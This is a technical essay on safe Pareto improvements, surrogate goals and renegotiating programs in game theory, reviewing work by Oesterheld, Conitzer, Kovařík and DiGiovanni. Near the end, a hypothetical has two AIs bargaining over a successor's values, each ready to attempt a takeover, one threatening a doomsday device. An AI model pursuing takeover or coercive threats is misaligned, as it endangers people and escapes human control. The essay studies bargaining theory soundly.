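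| | T1 | T2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **F1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **F2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

Whatever Robot 2 does, Robot 1 gets more by stealing, so R1 and R2 drop out. When Robot 1 steals, Robot 2 gets at least 1 from tight control and nothing from free access, so F1 and F2 drop out too. Only the four outcomes in the top left corner remain. The robots still have to settle on a project, and each side prefers a different one.

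Suppose Player 1 forbids her robot to steal and changes nothing else. Robot 2 now gains nothing from tight control, so it allows free access, which leaves the four outcomes in the bottom right corner. Each is better for both players than the default outcome with the same project choices. But this isn't yet an SPI, because the robots might now choose different projects from those they would have chosen by default.

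Player 2's payoffs are each 1 higher than in the matching default outcomes, which shouldn't affect how his robot plays. Player 1's payoffs rise by 1 in three outcomes but by 2 in the fourth, where Robot 1 works on Project 2 and Robot 2 on Project 1. By default, Robot 1 should choose Project 1 if it assigns a probability above 1/4 to Robot 2 choosing Project 1. After the ban on stealing, the threshold is 1/3. Robot 1 therefore has slightly less reason to choose Project 1, and the two bargaining problems are not isomorphic.

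Either player could lose from this. If the robots would have chosen Project 1 by default and now choose Project 2, Player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3, and the opposite switch does the same to Player 2's. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention only Player 2's worry, although the higher threshold gives Player 1 more reason to worry.

Player 1 can remove the danger by also changing the payoffs her robot pursues. She tells it to value R1 against F1 at 4, R2 against F2 at 2, and the two outcomes with different projects at 1 each. These are the values it would have had as a thief under tight control. The new bargaining problem is isomorphic to the default one, and the two assumptions about representatives imply that the robots choose the same projects in both.

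| Outcome by default | Matching outcome in the new game | True payoffs by default | True payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | R1, F1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| T1, C2 | R1, F2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C1 | R2, F1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| T2, C2 | R2, F2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain at least 1 in every row. Adding a constant to all of a robot's payoffs doesn't affect its play, so Player 1 could achieve the same result by telling her robot to value R2 against F1 at 2 instead of 3 and changing no other payoff.

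Player 2 doesn't have to commit to anything or adopt a new instruction. He could even do without a representative and choose an action himself after seeing Player 1's instruction. But he does need to be able to trust that instruction. He can see afterwards whether Robot 1 stole, but he can't tell from its choice of project which payoffs it was pursuing. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game, and uses the term "disarmament" for a promise not to take certain actions.

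### Why not simply impose terms?

If only one player can commit, she may not need to care about the other's default payoff. Player 1 could order her robot to play R1 unconditionally. Robot 2's best reply is F1, which gives Player 1 5. No outcome of the SPI gives her more, and one where both robots work on Project 2 gives her only 3. Player 2 gets 3, which is less than the 4 he would have got if the robots had settled on Project 2 by default.

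Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the right way to analyse one-sided commitment, but they reply that the committing player can't always count on the other side to accept a bad deal. If Player 2 responds to R1 with tight control, both players get 0. Suppose that under the SPI the robots would settle on either project with equal probability, so the SPI is worth 4 to Player 1. Imposing R1 is then better for her only if Player 2 would retaliate with probability below 1/5.

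Retaliation hurts the player who carries it out, so it needs explaining. Player 2 may be unable to give his robot new payoffs but still able to commit it to punishing any trick that leaves him worse off. He may also have come into the situation with such a commitment, as many people seem to have through their sense of fairness and desire for revenge. If he expects to deal with others later, he may want a reputation for resisting coercion. He would also benefit from a reputation for going along with SPIs, since they never leave him worse off than the default.

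Oesterheld and Conitzer's evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people often settle on an equal split instead.

These experiments also suggest a limit to the argument. A tiny offer is still better for the responder than no deal, so a responder who rejects it is punishing an unequal gain, and might also reject a unilateral SPI that gave nearly all the benefit to the committing side. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead compare the offer with an equal split, because that is the symmetric equilibrium when both players move at the same time. By that standard, a tiny offer leaves the responder worse off. Whether a one-sided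 SPI provokes retaliation may therefore depend on whether both sides have the same default in mind.

### How hard it is to find an improvement

In games with few actions, one can find an SPI by inspection. For larger games, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how much computation it takes to decide whether the two assumptions yield any nontrivial SPI. An SPI is trivial if the new game and the original become identical once one removes the strictly dominated actions from both.

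The search first removes strictly dominated actions until none are left, which a computer can do quickly when the game is given as a payoff table. It then matches each surviving action with an action of the original game, so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, each country has two surviving actions and can match them with any two of its four actions, in either order. That makes 12 possibilities per country and 144 in total. Only the SPI and the matching that changes nothing leave nobody worse off.

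The number of possible matchings grows very quickly with the number of actions. If each player has 20 actions, of which 10 survive, there are more than $10^{23}$ matchings. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision problem is NP-complete, even for two players. A computer can therefore check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time for every game. The problem is also NP-complete if one asks only for strict SPIs or only for unilateral ones.

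The proof shows that a fast method for finding SPIs would also solve the subgraph isomorphism problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a large graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them, contains a copy of a smaller one. Oesterheld and Conitzer write each graph as a table of payoffs, with a 1 for each pair of points that a line connects and a 0 for every other pair. The actions that survive elimination represent the smaller graph. An SPI must not lower any payoff, so it has to map every 1 to another 1, which means mapping every line in the smaller graph to a line in the large one. Finding an SPI then amounts to finding a copy of the smaller graph in the large one.

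This describes the hardest cases. If a game has $m$ actions in total, counting all players, and $l$ of them survive elimination, an algorithm can answer the question in $O(m^l)$ steps, roughly by trying every matching. That is manageable if $l$ is small, even if the original game is large. Finding an SPI is also easier if the principals can attach any outcomes they like to purely symbolic moves. The search then takes polynomial time, because they can replace one bad outcome without having to fit the others into the existing table.

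A game can have exponentially many SPIs, so a principal who wanted to compare them all might not even be able to list them. Many real situations are also too large to write out as a payoff table, and in some more compact formats even finding the strictly dominated actions is hard.

### Comparing games without predicting them

The 2022 paper is about principals who alter one given game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) is about someone who has to choose which of several games other people will play. The chooser might be a friend of the players or an official designing the rules of a market. Each game may have several equilibria, so the chooser can't simply predict each game's outcome and pick the game with the best one.

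Their opening example has three versions of Chicken, called A, B and C. A has a strictly dominated action, and B is the same game without it. C is B with every payoff $x$ replaced by $2x+4$, so the two are isomorphic. If the players would crash in A, they would crash in B, and therefore also in C. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome. If B has the payoffs of the Chicken game described earlier, a crash is worth 0 to each driver in A and 4 in C, and mutual swerving is worth 6 in A and 16 in C. The chooser should therefore pick C over A, even without knowing who will swerve.

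Doubling the drivers' payoffs and adding 4 doesn't change how they play, but it greatly changes how well off they are. The chooser therefore needs to be able to compare a player's payoffs across games, which is possible if, for example, they are all amounts of money.

To study such reasoning in general, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a binary constraint structure. It consists of variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and constraints on which values pairs of variables can have together. Here the variables are games, the values are outcomes, and the constraints are outcome correspondences. A satisfying assignment picks one outcome for each game without violating any constraint. Game $Y$ is a safe improvement on game $X$ if, in every satisfying assignment, the outcome of $Y$ is at least as good as that of $X$. "Good" can mean whatever the chooser cares about, such as one player's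 interests or the designer's profit. If it means good for every player, $Y$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $X$.

One can derive new correspondences from old ones with a few simple rules. The most useful are chaining, as in the example with the three games, and intersection, which takes two correspondences between the same pair of games and keeps only the outcomes that both allow.

Two games from the 2025 paper show what combining assumptions can achieve. In each game, both players choose between a high action H and a low action L.

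| First game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **L** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Second game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **L** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every change from the first game to the second makes H more attractive compared with L, so it seems reasonable to assume that a player who would choose H in the first game would also choose it in the second. This assumption alone doesn't make the second game a safe improvement. Two players who would both choose L in the first game, for 7 each, might choose different actions in the second and get 1 and 3. The second game is a safe Pareto improvement on the first if we also assume that the players always reach an equilibrium without randomisation, which in both games means that they choose the same action. Players who would both choose H in the first game still do so in the second, and get 9 and 8 instead of 8 each. Players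 who would both choose L either still do so or both switch to H, and neither outcome is worse for anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the equilibrium assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria, because it rules out the coordination failures that SPIs are meant to guard against.

The simple rules can miss improvements. Suppose that four games each have three possible outcomes, labelled red, blue and green, and that no two games can end in the same colour. These constraints contradict each other, because there are only three colours. But any three of the games can satisfy them, and each rule applies to at most three games at once, so applying the rules never reveals the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt this example to consistent assumptions and show that the rules can then miss an SPI.

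If the chooser may assume arbitrary correspondences between games, deciding whether one listed game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer is easy to check, because a single satisfying assignment in which the supposed improvement does worse refutes it. The problem stays this hard even if all the games are small and the chooser cares only about Pareto improvements. However, the proof relies on rather contrived assumptions, which link the players' choices across games in ways that their payoffs don't explain and that only some shared context, such as a focal point, could justify.

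More natural assumptions make the problem much easier. A set of correspondences is max-closed if one can rank the outcomes of each game in such a way that, whenever a correspondence $\Phi$ allows the pairs $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, it also allows

$$(\max(x_1,x_2),\ \max(y_1,y_2)).$$

The ranking is only a mathematical device and needn't reflect which outcomes are better. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for max-closed correspondences, the simple rules find every safe improvement in polynomial time. The two assumptions from 2022 are max-closed, as are the two in the example with H and L.

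The polynomial-time method doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness result from 2022, because it starts from a list of games. A principal who is free to rewrite an instruction has infinitely many possible games to consider, since the new payoffs can be any numbers. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if a safe improvement follows from infinitely many assumptions, it follows from finitely many of them. They use this to strengthen the 2022 result, which concerned only SPIs that a particular set of rules could derive. The stronger version covers every SPI that the two assumptions imply, so better rules of inference would not make the search easier.

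### Which improvement?

Parties that have found several SPIs may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They illustrate it by giving each country in the Demand Game another action, DL′. It works like DL, except that if both countries play it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The parliaments can now replace war with either of two harmless outcomes. If both countries play DL, each gets 1. If both play DL′, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0, assuming that this annexation is worth the same as any other. Both outcomes are far better than war, which gives each country −5, but Aliceland prefers DL′ and Bobbesia prefers DL.

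In other games, a principal may not know which SPI it prefers. One SPI might mainly improve the outcome of a clash, while another mainly improves the peaceful outcomes. To compare them, the principal would need to know how likely a clash is, but SPIs were meant to let principals avoid such forecasts.

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede the problem but argue that a party can benefit from SPIs without solving it. The party can accept whichever SPI the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't itself be safely improved. If Bobbesia does this and Aliceland demands DL′, Bobbesia gets 0 instead of −5 whenever there would have been a war, and loses nothing otherwise.

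A party that follows this policy can't do worse than the default, but it might not gain anything either. Suppose Aliceland had another action, which turned a clash into an invasion of an unarmed Bobbesia. In the Demand Game, this outcome is worth 5 to Aliceland and −5 to Bobbesia. Replacing war with this invasion is still an SPI under the weak definition, because Bobbesia is no worse off. No further safe improvement is possible, since no other outcome gives Aliceland 5. A fully compliant Bobbesia would have to accept the invasion. Bobbesia could insist on some minimum gain, but the two countries would then have to bargain over the minimum.

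The policy also depends on what the other side does. If both parliaments wait to accept the other's demand, neither names an SPI, so they need a rule for that case. Suppose they agree to toss a coin between the two SPIs. In the cases where the commissions would clash, the parliaments then face these average payoffs, with the default as the result if both insist:

| | Bobbesia accepts | Bobbesia insists on DL |
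|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland accepts** | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Aliceland insists on DL′** | 2, 0 | −5, −5 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each parliament does best by insisting while the other accepts, and both do worst if both insist. The parliaments delegated to the commissions because they didn't want to solve an equilibrium selection problem, but now they face one themselves.

Another rule would be to use DL if neither side makes a demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a symmetric SPI may be a natural choice when the underlying game is symmetric, as the Demand Game is without its dominated actions. Under this rule, Bobbesia has no reason to insist, because if Aliceland accepts, Bobbesia gets 1 from a clash whether or not it insists. But Aliceland then has good reason to insist on DL′, knowing that Bobbesia does better by giving in. In an asymmetric game, there may be no natural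 choice.

If neither side gives in, the result depends on how each instruction handles a mismatch. An instruction to fall back on the default leaves both countries where they would have been without SPIs. If the parliaments used the text-matching program described earlier but chose different SPIs, they would go to war for certain, even if their commissions would have kept the peace. Falling back on the default avoids this but removes the threat that kept each side from deviating. DiGiovanni and colleagues later found a partial solution, using programs that renegotiate after a failed bargain.

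## Objections to the argument, from 2021 on

The SPI selection problem arises when the parties agree that each candidate is an improvement. Other objections concern the reasoning behind SPIs. One is that the parties' default may change once they know about SPIs. Another is that an instruction can improve on the default and still be a poor choice, because another option may be better.

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík worked out the first objection in 2021, in a piece funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which lists it among the main writings on surrogate goals. Kovařík aimed to see how much the objections weaken the argument, and didn't present them as new. Most had already appeared in Baumann's posts or in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper.

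### A default that moves

Kovařík's example is a caravan that has to pass a group of bandits. The caravan's trip is worth 10, and each side spends 1 on food. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they can forage, so the caravan gets 9 and they get 0. If they ambush it and it gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the rest, which leaves each with 3. If it resists, the fight destroys the goods, injures both sides and leaves each with −2. By default, the bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in.

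Suppose that the bandits come unarmed, and that the caravan responds exactly as it would to armed bandits. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4 instead of 3. If it resists, it keeps its goods and gets 9, and the bandits get −1. Both sides prefer each of these outcomes to the corresponding one with armed bandits, so the change looks like an SPI.

Kovařík then considers the earlier stage, in which the merchant instructs the caravan and the leader instructs the bandits. The merchant is always willing to use the SPI, and the bandits always make a demand. Each pair of payoffs lists the merchant's first.

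| | Bandits refuse the SPI | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandit leader does better by using the SPI whatever the merchant does. But once the bandits are unarmed, the merchant does better by telling the caravan to resist. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where the bandits get −1, compared with the 3 they got when no one knew about SPIs.

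This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem. The theorem compares $\Pi(\Gamma^s)$ with $\Pi(\Gamma)$, where the same $\Pi$ describes how the representatives play both games. In each row of the table, both sides are better off with the SPI. The bandits lose because the existence of the SPI moves the merchant from the first row to the second, and the theorem doesn't cover changes in $\Pi$.

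So the argument must also assume that, outside the situation the SPI covers, principals and representatives act as though SPIs did not exist. Kovařík illustrates this with a "Surrogate Fairy", whose existence nobody has ever suspected. She appears after the principals have sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them, and offers a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. Everyone can safely sign in that story, but principals who expected her might choose different representatives.

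It would be hard to catch a principal making its AI more aggressive, since the principal might tell the AI to change itself and leave no trace. Or the principal might come to favour tougher negotiators without noticing, because conflict now does less harm. If policies vary at random and successful ones spread, tougher policies could also take over without anyone intending it. Suppose a share $s$ of bandits uses the SPI and the rest carry weapons. A caravan that resists then gets $9s-2(1-s)$ on average, and one that gives in gets $4s+3(1-s)$, so resisting gets more on average once over half of the bandits use the SPI.

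Few people would object to the bandits losing their income. If their leader can disband the group and farm for a payoff of 1, the leader does so, and the merchant gets 9. But Kovařík also considers replacing the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers leave, a caravan that still makes the trip gets −1, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0. Without the SPI, there is an equilibrium in which the caravan pays and each side gets 3. With it, the rangers can't resist using the SPI, the caravan then refuses to pay, and the rangers quit. The merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1, so the availability of the SPI makes both worse off.

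The outcome differs in other settings. If the same parties meet repeatedly, the bandits can threaten to bring their weapons back if caravans start resisting, which can keep both sides' payoffs at 4. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant decides, their best move is to refuse the SPI, because the caravan then has to give in. The bandits get 3, and the SPI has no effect. Kovařík concludes that one can't tell whether an SPI will help by looking only at the game it modifies.

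The caravan example doesn't quite meet Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditions, since it deletes an action (giving in to unarmed as well as armed demands) that is only weakly dominated. The objection still applies to the original argument, though, because the Demand Game has the same problem. Once a clash between the commissions is harmless, each parliament would like a commission that always demands the desert, and if both appoint one, they get the result the invented −5 was meant to prevent.

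### Can a party promise not to change?

Oesterheld agreed that the assumption is necessary but disputed that it is so unrealistic. In a reply that DiGiovanni quotes, he granted that there would be a problem if someone planned to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and trained their AI systems differently in the meantime because they knew surrogate goals were coming. But an agent that changes its own goals immediately is in a better position, because the new goals guide all its later decisions.

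He also thought that ordinary contracts could sometimes work. Two parties could each send a lawyer and agree to pay the lawyers based only on the payoffs in the modified game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore this. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, though Oesterheld doubted that people can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer will be. Kovařík suspected that people are better at this than they realise.

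A second reply is that the caravan made the wrong promise. It promised to treat unarmed demands like armed ones, and it can keep that promise by resisting both. The bandits should instead insist that the caravan work out how often it would resist if armed demands were the only kind, and then stick to that rate. Kovařík agreed that this would work but did not know how to make such a commitment. A world in which nobody had thought of unarmed demands might have had a very different history, and it may not be clear who "the caravan" is in that world. Kovařík found the commitment more plausible for a single very powerful AI than for human institutions that keep choosing and replacing AI representatives.

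I think both replies work best when one agent makes the change early and then makes all the relevant decisions.

DiGiovanni has since turned the second promise into a condition called foreknowledge independence, crediting both Kovařík's objection and Baumann's requirement that surrogate goals leave threats equally attractive.

### Private information and other limits

Kovařík's remaining objections concern how much an SPI can achieve even if nobody changes policy in response to it. The most serious is that the parties may not know each other's payoffs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) had already named private information as one of two key obstacles. The threatener or the target usually won't know exactly how attractive it is to threaten the surrogate goal rather than the original one.

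Baumann's follow-up, *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), estimates what a mismatch costs. Suppose that carrying out a threat costs the target $T$ and the threatener $C$, and that a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 measures how credible the threat is. If the target pays a ransom $R$, it gains $\alpha T-R$ compared with no deal, and the threatener gains $\alpha C+R$. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, picks the $R$ that maximises the product of the two, which is

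$$R=\frac{\alpha(T-C)}{2}.$$

The ransom rises as the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat falls. With $\alpha=1$ and $T=10$, a threat that costs the threatener 4 yields a ransom of 3, while a surrogate threat that costs only 2 yields a ransom of 4. A target that doesn't know $C$ can't choose a surrogate goal that keeps the ransom unchanged.

Kovařík shows how the same ignorance can hinder joint contracts. Suppose two players want the same role, which is worth 3 to whoever gets it, and a clash is worth 0 to each. Replacing the clash with a coin toss for the role gives each player 1.5 on average. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the second player secretly gets 2 from a clash, a player of that kind will reject the coin toss. A lottery weighted to give the first player 1 and the second 2 on average would always be acceptable, but in the other nine cases it is unfair to the first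 player. The players could report their payoffs privately to a trusted third party, who would choose a replacement that suits both. If they expect to meet again, though, either might refuse an acceptable SPI to look like someone who needs a better offer.

SPIs also leave much of the bargaining in place. If two parties can choose among many efficient divisions and get nothing when they choose different ones, no SPI can improve on those divisions. Oesterheld replied that this is a limitation and not an objection, just as failing to cure cancer is no objection to the smallpox vaccine. An SPI could still replace the outcomes in which both parties get nothing.

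Kovařík also asked why people don't already use SPIs, given that contracts and reputations make at least some human commitments credible. Two people who shout at each other but don't come to blows may already be doing something similar. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy, as possible precedents, though with important differences. An agreement between companies to avoid costly competition would often break antitrust law, which exists for good reason because customers benefit from that competition. In cases that resemble blackmail, signing a contract may amount to admitting a crime. Kovařík guessed, with about 75% confidence, that SPIs would prove to be a reformulation of informal methods that people already use, with similar benefits and limits. This is weak evidence about AI systems, which may be able to make commitments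 that people can't.

### Better than the default, but why not something else?

Even if the default stays fixed, showing that an instruction is better than the default doesn't show that a principal should choose it. Oesterheld himself raised this problem in a post called "A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements". Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the safe improvement relation as an application of dominance across the cases that the chooser considers possible. Dominance settles the choice if a principal has only two options, but with three it may rule out the worst and leave the other two unranked.

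A game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld can illustrate this, although they use it for a different purpose. In this version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but swerving strictly dominates conceding. If the drivers can commit to conceding and to paying each other, they can construct an SPI. For example, where the first driver would have won, with payoffs of 5 and 1, the second instead concedes and the first pays the second 3, so the payoffs become 5 and 3.

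The same abilities allow a much simpler deal. The second driver concedes, the first pays over 4, and each has 4 for certain.

| Outcome by default | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the SPI | Payoffs under the simple deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

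The SPI is at least as good as the default in every row, whereas a driver who would have won loses 1 by accepting the simple deal. But if the drivers would have crashed, the simple deal is 6 better for each of them than the SPI. The SPI has to keep a clash bad for the drivers so that they still face the same gamble.

A driver should prefer the SPI to the simple deal only if its chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by more than six times the chance of a crash. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each goes straight with probability 1/6. The default is worth about 2.7 to each driver, the SPI about 3.8 and the simple deal 4, so both should take the simple deal. A driver who expects a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of crashing values the SPI at 4.3 and should prefer it. A driver who has no probabilities for these outcomes can't rank the SPI against the simple deal.

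Sauerberg and Oesterheld write that players should prefer the new game to the original one regardless of their beliefs. Given their assumptions, that is right, and it is a reason to reject the default. But it doesn't by itself give a driver a reason to choose the safe Pareto improvement over the simple deal.

One could defend the SPI by pointing out that the default is what happens if the drivers agree on nothing. Neither driver can then reject the SPI on the grounds that no deal might have been better for them, whereas an optimistic driver can reject the simple deal for that reason. I think this is a reasonable case for proposing an SPI first, but it depends on the drivers actually falling back on the default. A driver who could visibly commit to going straight could also compare the SPI with the likely result of that commitment.

 

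### Two ways to close the gap

DiGiovanni restates the problem in terms of the games that principals assign. Oesterheld and Conitzer guarantee only that everyone does at least as well under $\Pi(\Gamma^s)$ as under $\Pi(\Gamma)$, in which the representatives play the true game. Someone could still do worse than under $\Pi(\Gamma^*)$, where $\Gamma^*$ is another game the principals could have assigned. The simple deal amounts to a $\Gamma^*$ with a single outcome.

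Requiring an instruction to beat every possible $\Gamma^*$ would be too strict. In the driving example, the instruction would in some cases have to give each driver at least 5, but their payoffs never total more than 8.

Oesterheld's post discusses a way around this called decision factorization, which means splitting one large choice into smaller ones. With surrogate goals, the agent should adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make other commitments. The caravan table shows why the order might matter. Within each row, the SPI is better for both sides, so a merchant who decides about the SPI first, holding the later choice of row fixed, has a clear reason to adopt it. The merchant doesn't have to compare giving in under the SPI with resisting without it.

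Kovařík says one can't take for granted that the row stays fixed. A genuine surrogate goal offers an answer. An agent that minds a fight with unarmed bandits as much as one with armed bandits values resisting at −2 and giving in at 3. If the merchant hands the decision to such an agent, it gives in, and both sides get 4. But if the merchant chooses the row first, knowing that the bandits will be unarmed, nothing deters the merchant from resisting.

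Factorization therefore requires a reason to take the decisions in this order, and dominance isn't one. The merchant would gain by secretly deciding to resist before adopting the goal, if he could, so the bandits would need some way to check whether he had. Some options also don't divide neatly into "adopt the goal or not" and "everything else". The drivers' simple deal, for example, replaces the whole contest, so it is a direct alternative to the SPI.

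The other approach is to stop treating any default as special. DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI as a transformation $\mathbf{f}$ that applies to any combination of programs $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves every player at least as well off under $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})$ as under $\mathbf{p}$. They construct one mainly by having programs renegotiate after a failed bargain. If a principal finds some alternative $\mathbf{q}$ more attractive than the improved default, the same transformation applies to $\mathbf{q}$ as well. If $\mathbf{q}$ already leads to an efficient outcome, like the simple deal, the outcome stays the same.

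This means that the search for a better starting point is no longer a reason against using an SPI. But it doesn't determine which programs the principals should start from, since $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})$ can still be worse for someone than a different $\mathbf{q}$.

Each party must still want to join, which DiGiovanni treats as a separate question. The justification gap is the question of why principals should pick an improved default over options that are neither the default nor an improvement on it. A transformation that works for every starting point closes this gap, but its guarantee holds only for all parties using it compared with none using it. Each party chooses only its own program. It may accept that everyone would gain if all joined, and still worry that others will bargain harder once they see it is willing to join.

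## Programs that renegotiate after a failed bargain, 2024 to 2025

Whether a party should worry about harder bargaining depends on what it believes about the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe principals who have no probabilities for what the others will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in 2024 and at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2025, study players who assign probabilities to the programs the other player might submit, then submit the program with the highest expected payoff. They ask whether such a player would choose a program that renegotiates after a failed bargain, or avoid one for fear of losing bargaining power.

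### Players with beliefs

Let $\mathbf{p}=(p_1,p_2)$ be the two players' programs, and let $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p})$ be the outcome when each program reads the other and returns an action. Player $i$'s payoff is then $U_i(\mathbf{p})=u_i(\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p}))$. Player $i$ also has a belief $\beta_i$, a probability distribution over the other player's programs. The programs and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each program is a best choice given its owner's belief:

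$$p_i\in\arg\max_{p_i'}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_j\sim\beta_i}\left[U_i(p_i',p_j)\right].$$

The beliefs don't have to be correct, so the failed meeting in the scheduling problem described earlier is a subjective equilibrium.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, whatever program a player was going to submit and whatever the player's beliefs within a certain class, a modified version that can renegotiate does at least as well in expectation. This is stronger than showing that players renegotiate in some subjective equilibrium, which would mean little because many programs are a best choice under some belief.

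As mentioned earlier, they define an SPI as a transformation of the players' programs. Formally, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})=(f_1(p_1),f_2(p_2))$ is an SPI if

$$U_i(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p}))\geq U_i(\mathbf{p})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \mathbf{p},$$

and if some player strictly gains for at least one $\mathbf{p}$.

DiGiovanni explains that the 2022 definition is almost a special case of the newer one. In the 2022 definition, the original "programs" are the instruction to play the true game $\Gamma$, together with the representatives' way of playing games, $\Pi$. The new instructions turn $(\Pi,\Gamma)$ into $(\Pi,\Gamma^s)$. Nobody knows $\Pi$, so an improvement for every $\mathbf{p}$ means an improvement for every way the representatives might play. The newer definition also covers changes that don't involve a new game with invented payoffs. For example, the players can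 change only what happens when bargaining fails.

### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation function $r$ assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players, and in at least one case it assigns a replacement that is strictly better for somebody. A renegotiation program consists of such a function and a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. When it meets another program, it does the following:

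1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default against the other program and plays the action that the default returns.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out the outcome $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ that the two defaults would produce against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and compares the results.
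4. If both functions give the same replacement, it plays its owner's part in that replacement.
5. If they differ, it plays its owner's part in $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$.

In the scheduling problem, both people could use the function that replaces every failed meeting with slot 3. The defaults "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" clash, so both functions return slot 3 and each person gets 1 instead of 0. If the defaults agree on a slot, the function keeps it.

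If both players use the same renegotiation function, adding it to their programs is an SPI, because the result is always $r(\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p}))$, which is at least as good for both as $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{p})$. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, a renegotiation program doesn't require the two players' program texts to match. Their defaults can differ in any way, and if their proposed replacements differ, the players get their default outcome rather than a punishment.

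The method also avoids the most doubtful assumption of the 2022 approach, that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways, because a renegotiation program lets the original programs play the original game and then acts on the result. But each renegotiation program must be able to work out what both original programs would do. That is reasonable for deterministic programs that always halt, which DiGiovanni and colleagues assume for simplicity, but hardly for a parliamentary commission. The researchers think rougher versions of the method might work in practice. For instance, countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

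### The doomsday device

In a higher-stakes example from DiGiovanni, two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. If they don't agree, each will try to take over. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A's default is to demand that 50% of the successor's values be its own, no matter what. B's default is to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

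Now suppose that each AI turns its default into a renegotiation program, and that both propose replacing the doomsday outcome with one in which each side attempts a takeover without doomsday devices.

| | Default programs | Renegotiation programs |
|---|---|---|
| **A's demand** | 50% | 50% |
| **B's demand** | 80% | 80% |
| **If the demands are incompatible** | B triggers the device | Both attempt a takeover without such devices |

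A still asks for 50% and B still asks for 80%, whether or not the other side renegotiates. DiGiovanni calls this demand preservation. The AIs still fail to agree and still fight, but less destructively.

B also keeps its threat. If A's default had been a program that gives in to doomsday threats, it would have given in here too, because the defaults bargain as if renegotiation were impossible. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, B's program still demands 80% and triggers the device if the other program refuses.

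### Why a player would agree to renegotiate

The first main result is that each player weakly prefers some renegotiation program to any program that doesn't renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume the players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. More precisely, if two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default.

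The proof goes through what can happen when player 1 turns a default into a renegotiation program:

- If player 2's program doesn't renegotiate, player 1's program plays its default, and player 2's program responds as it would have to that default. The payoffs are the same as before.
- If player 2's program renegotiates but proposes a different replacement, both sides play their defaults. By the assumption, this again leads to the same payoffs as before.
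- If the proposals match, player 1 gets something at least as good as the default outcome.

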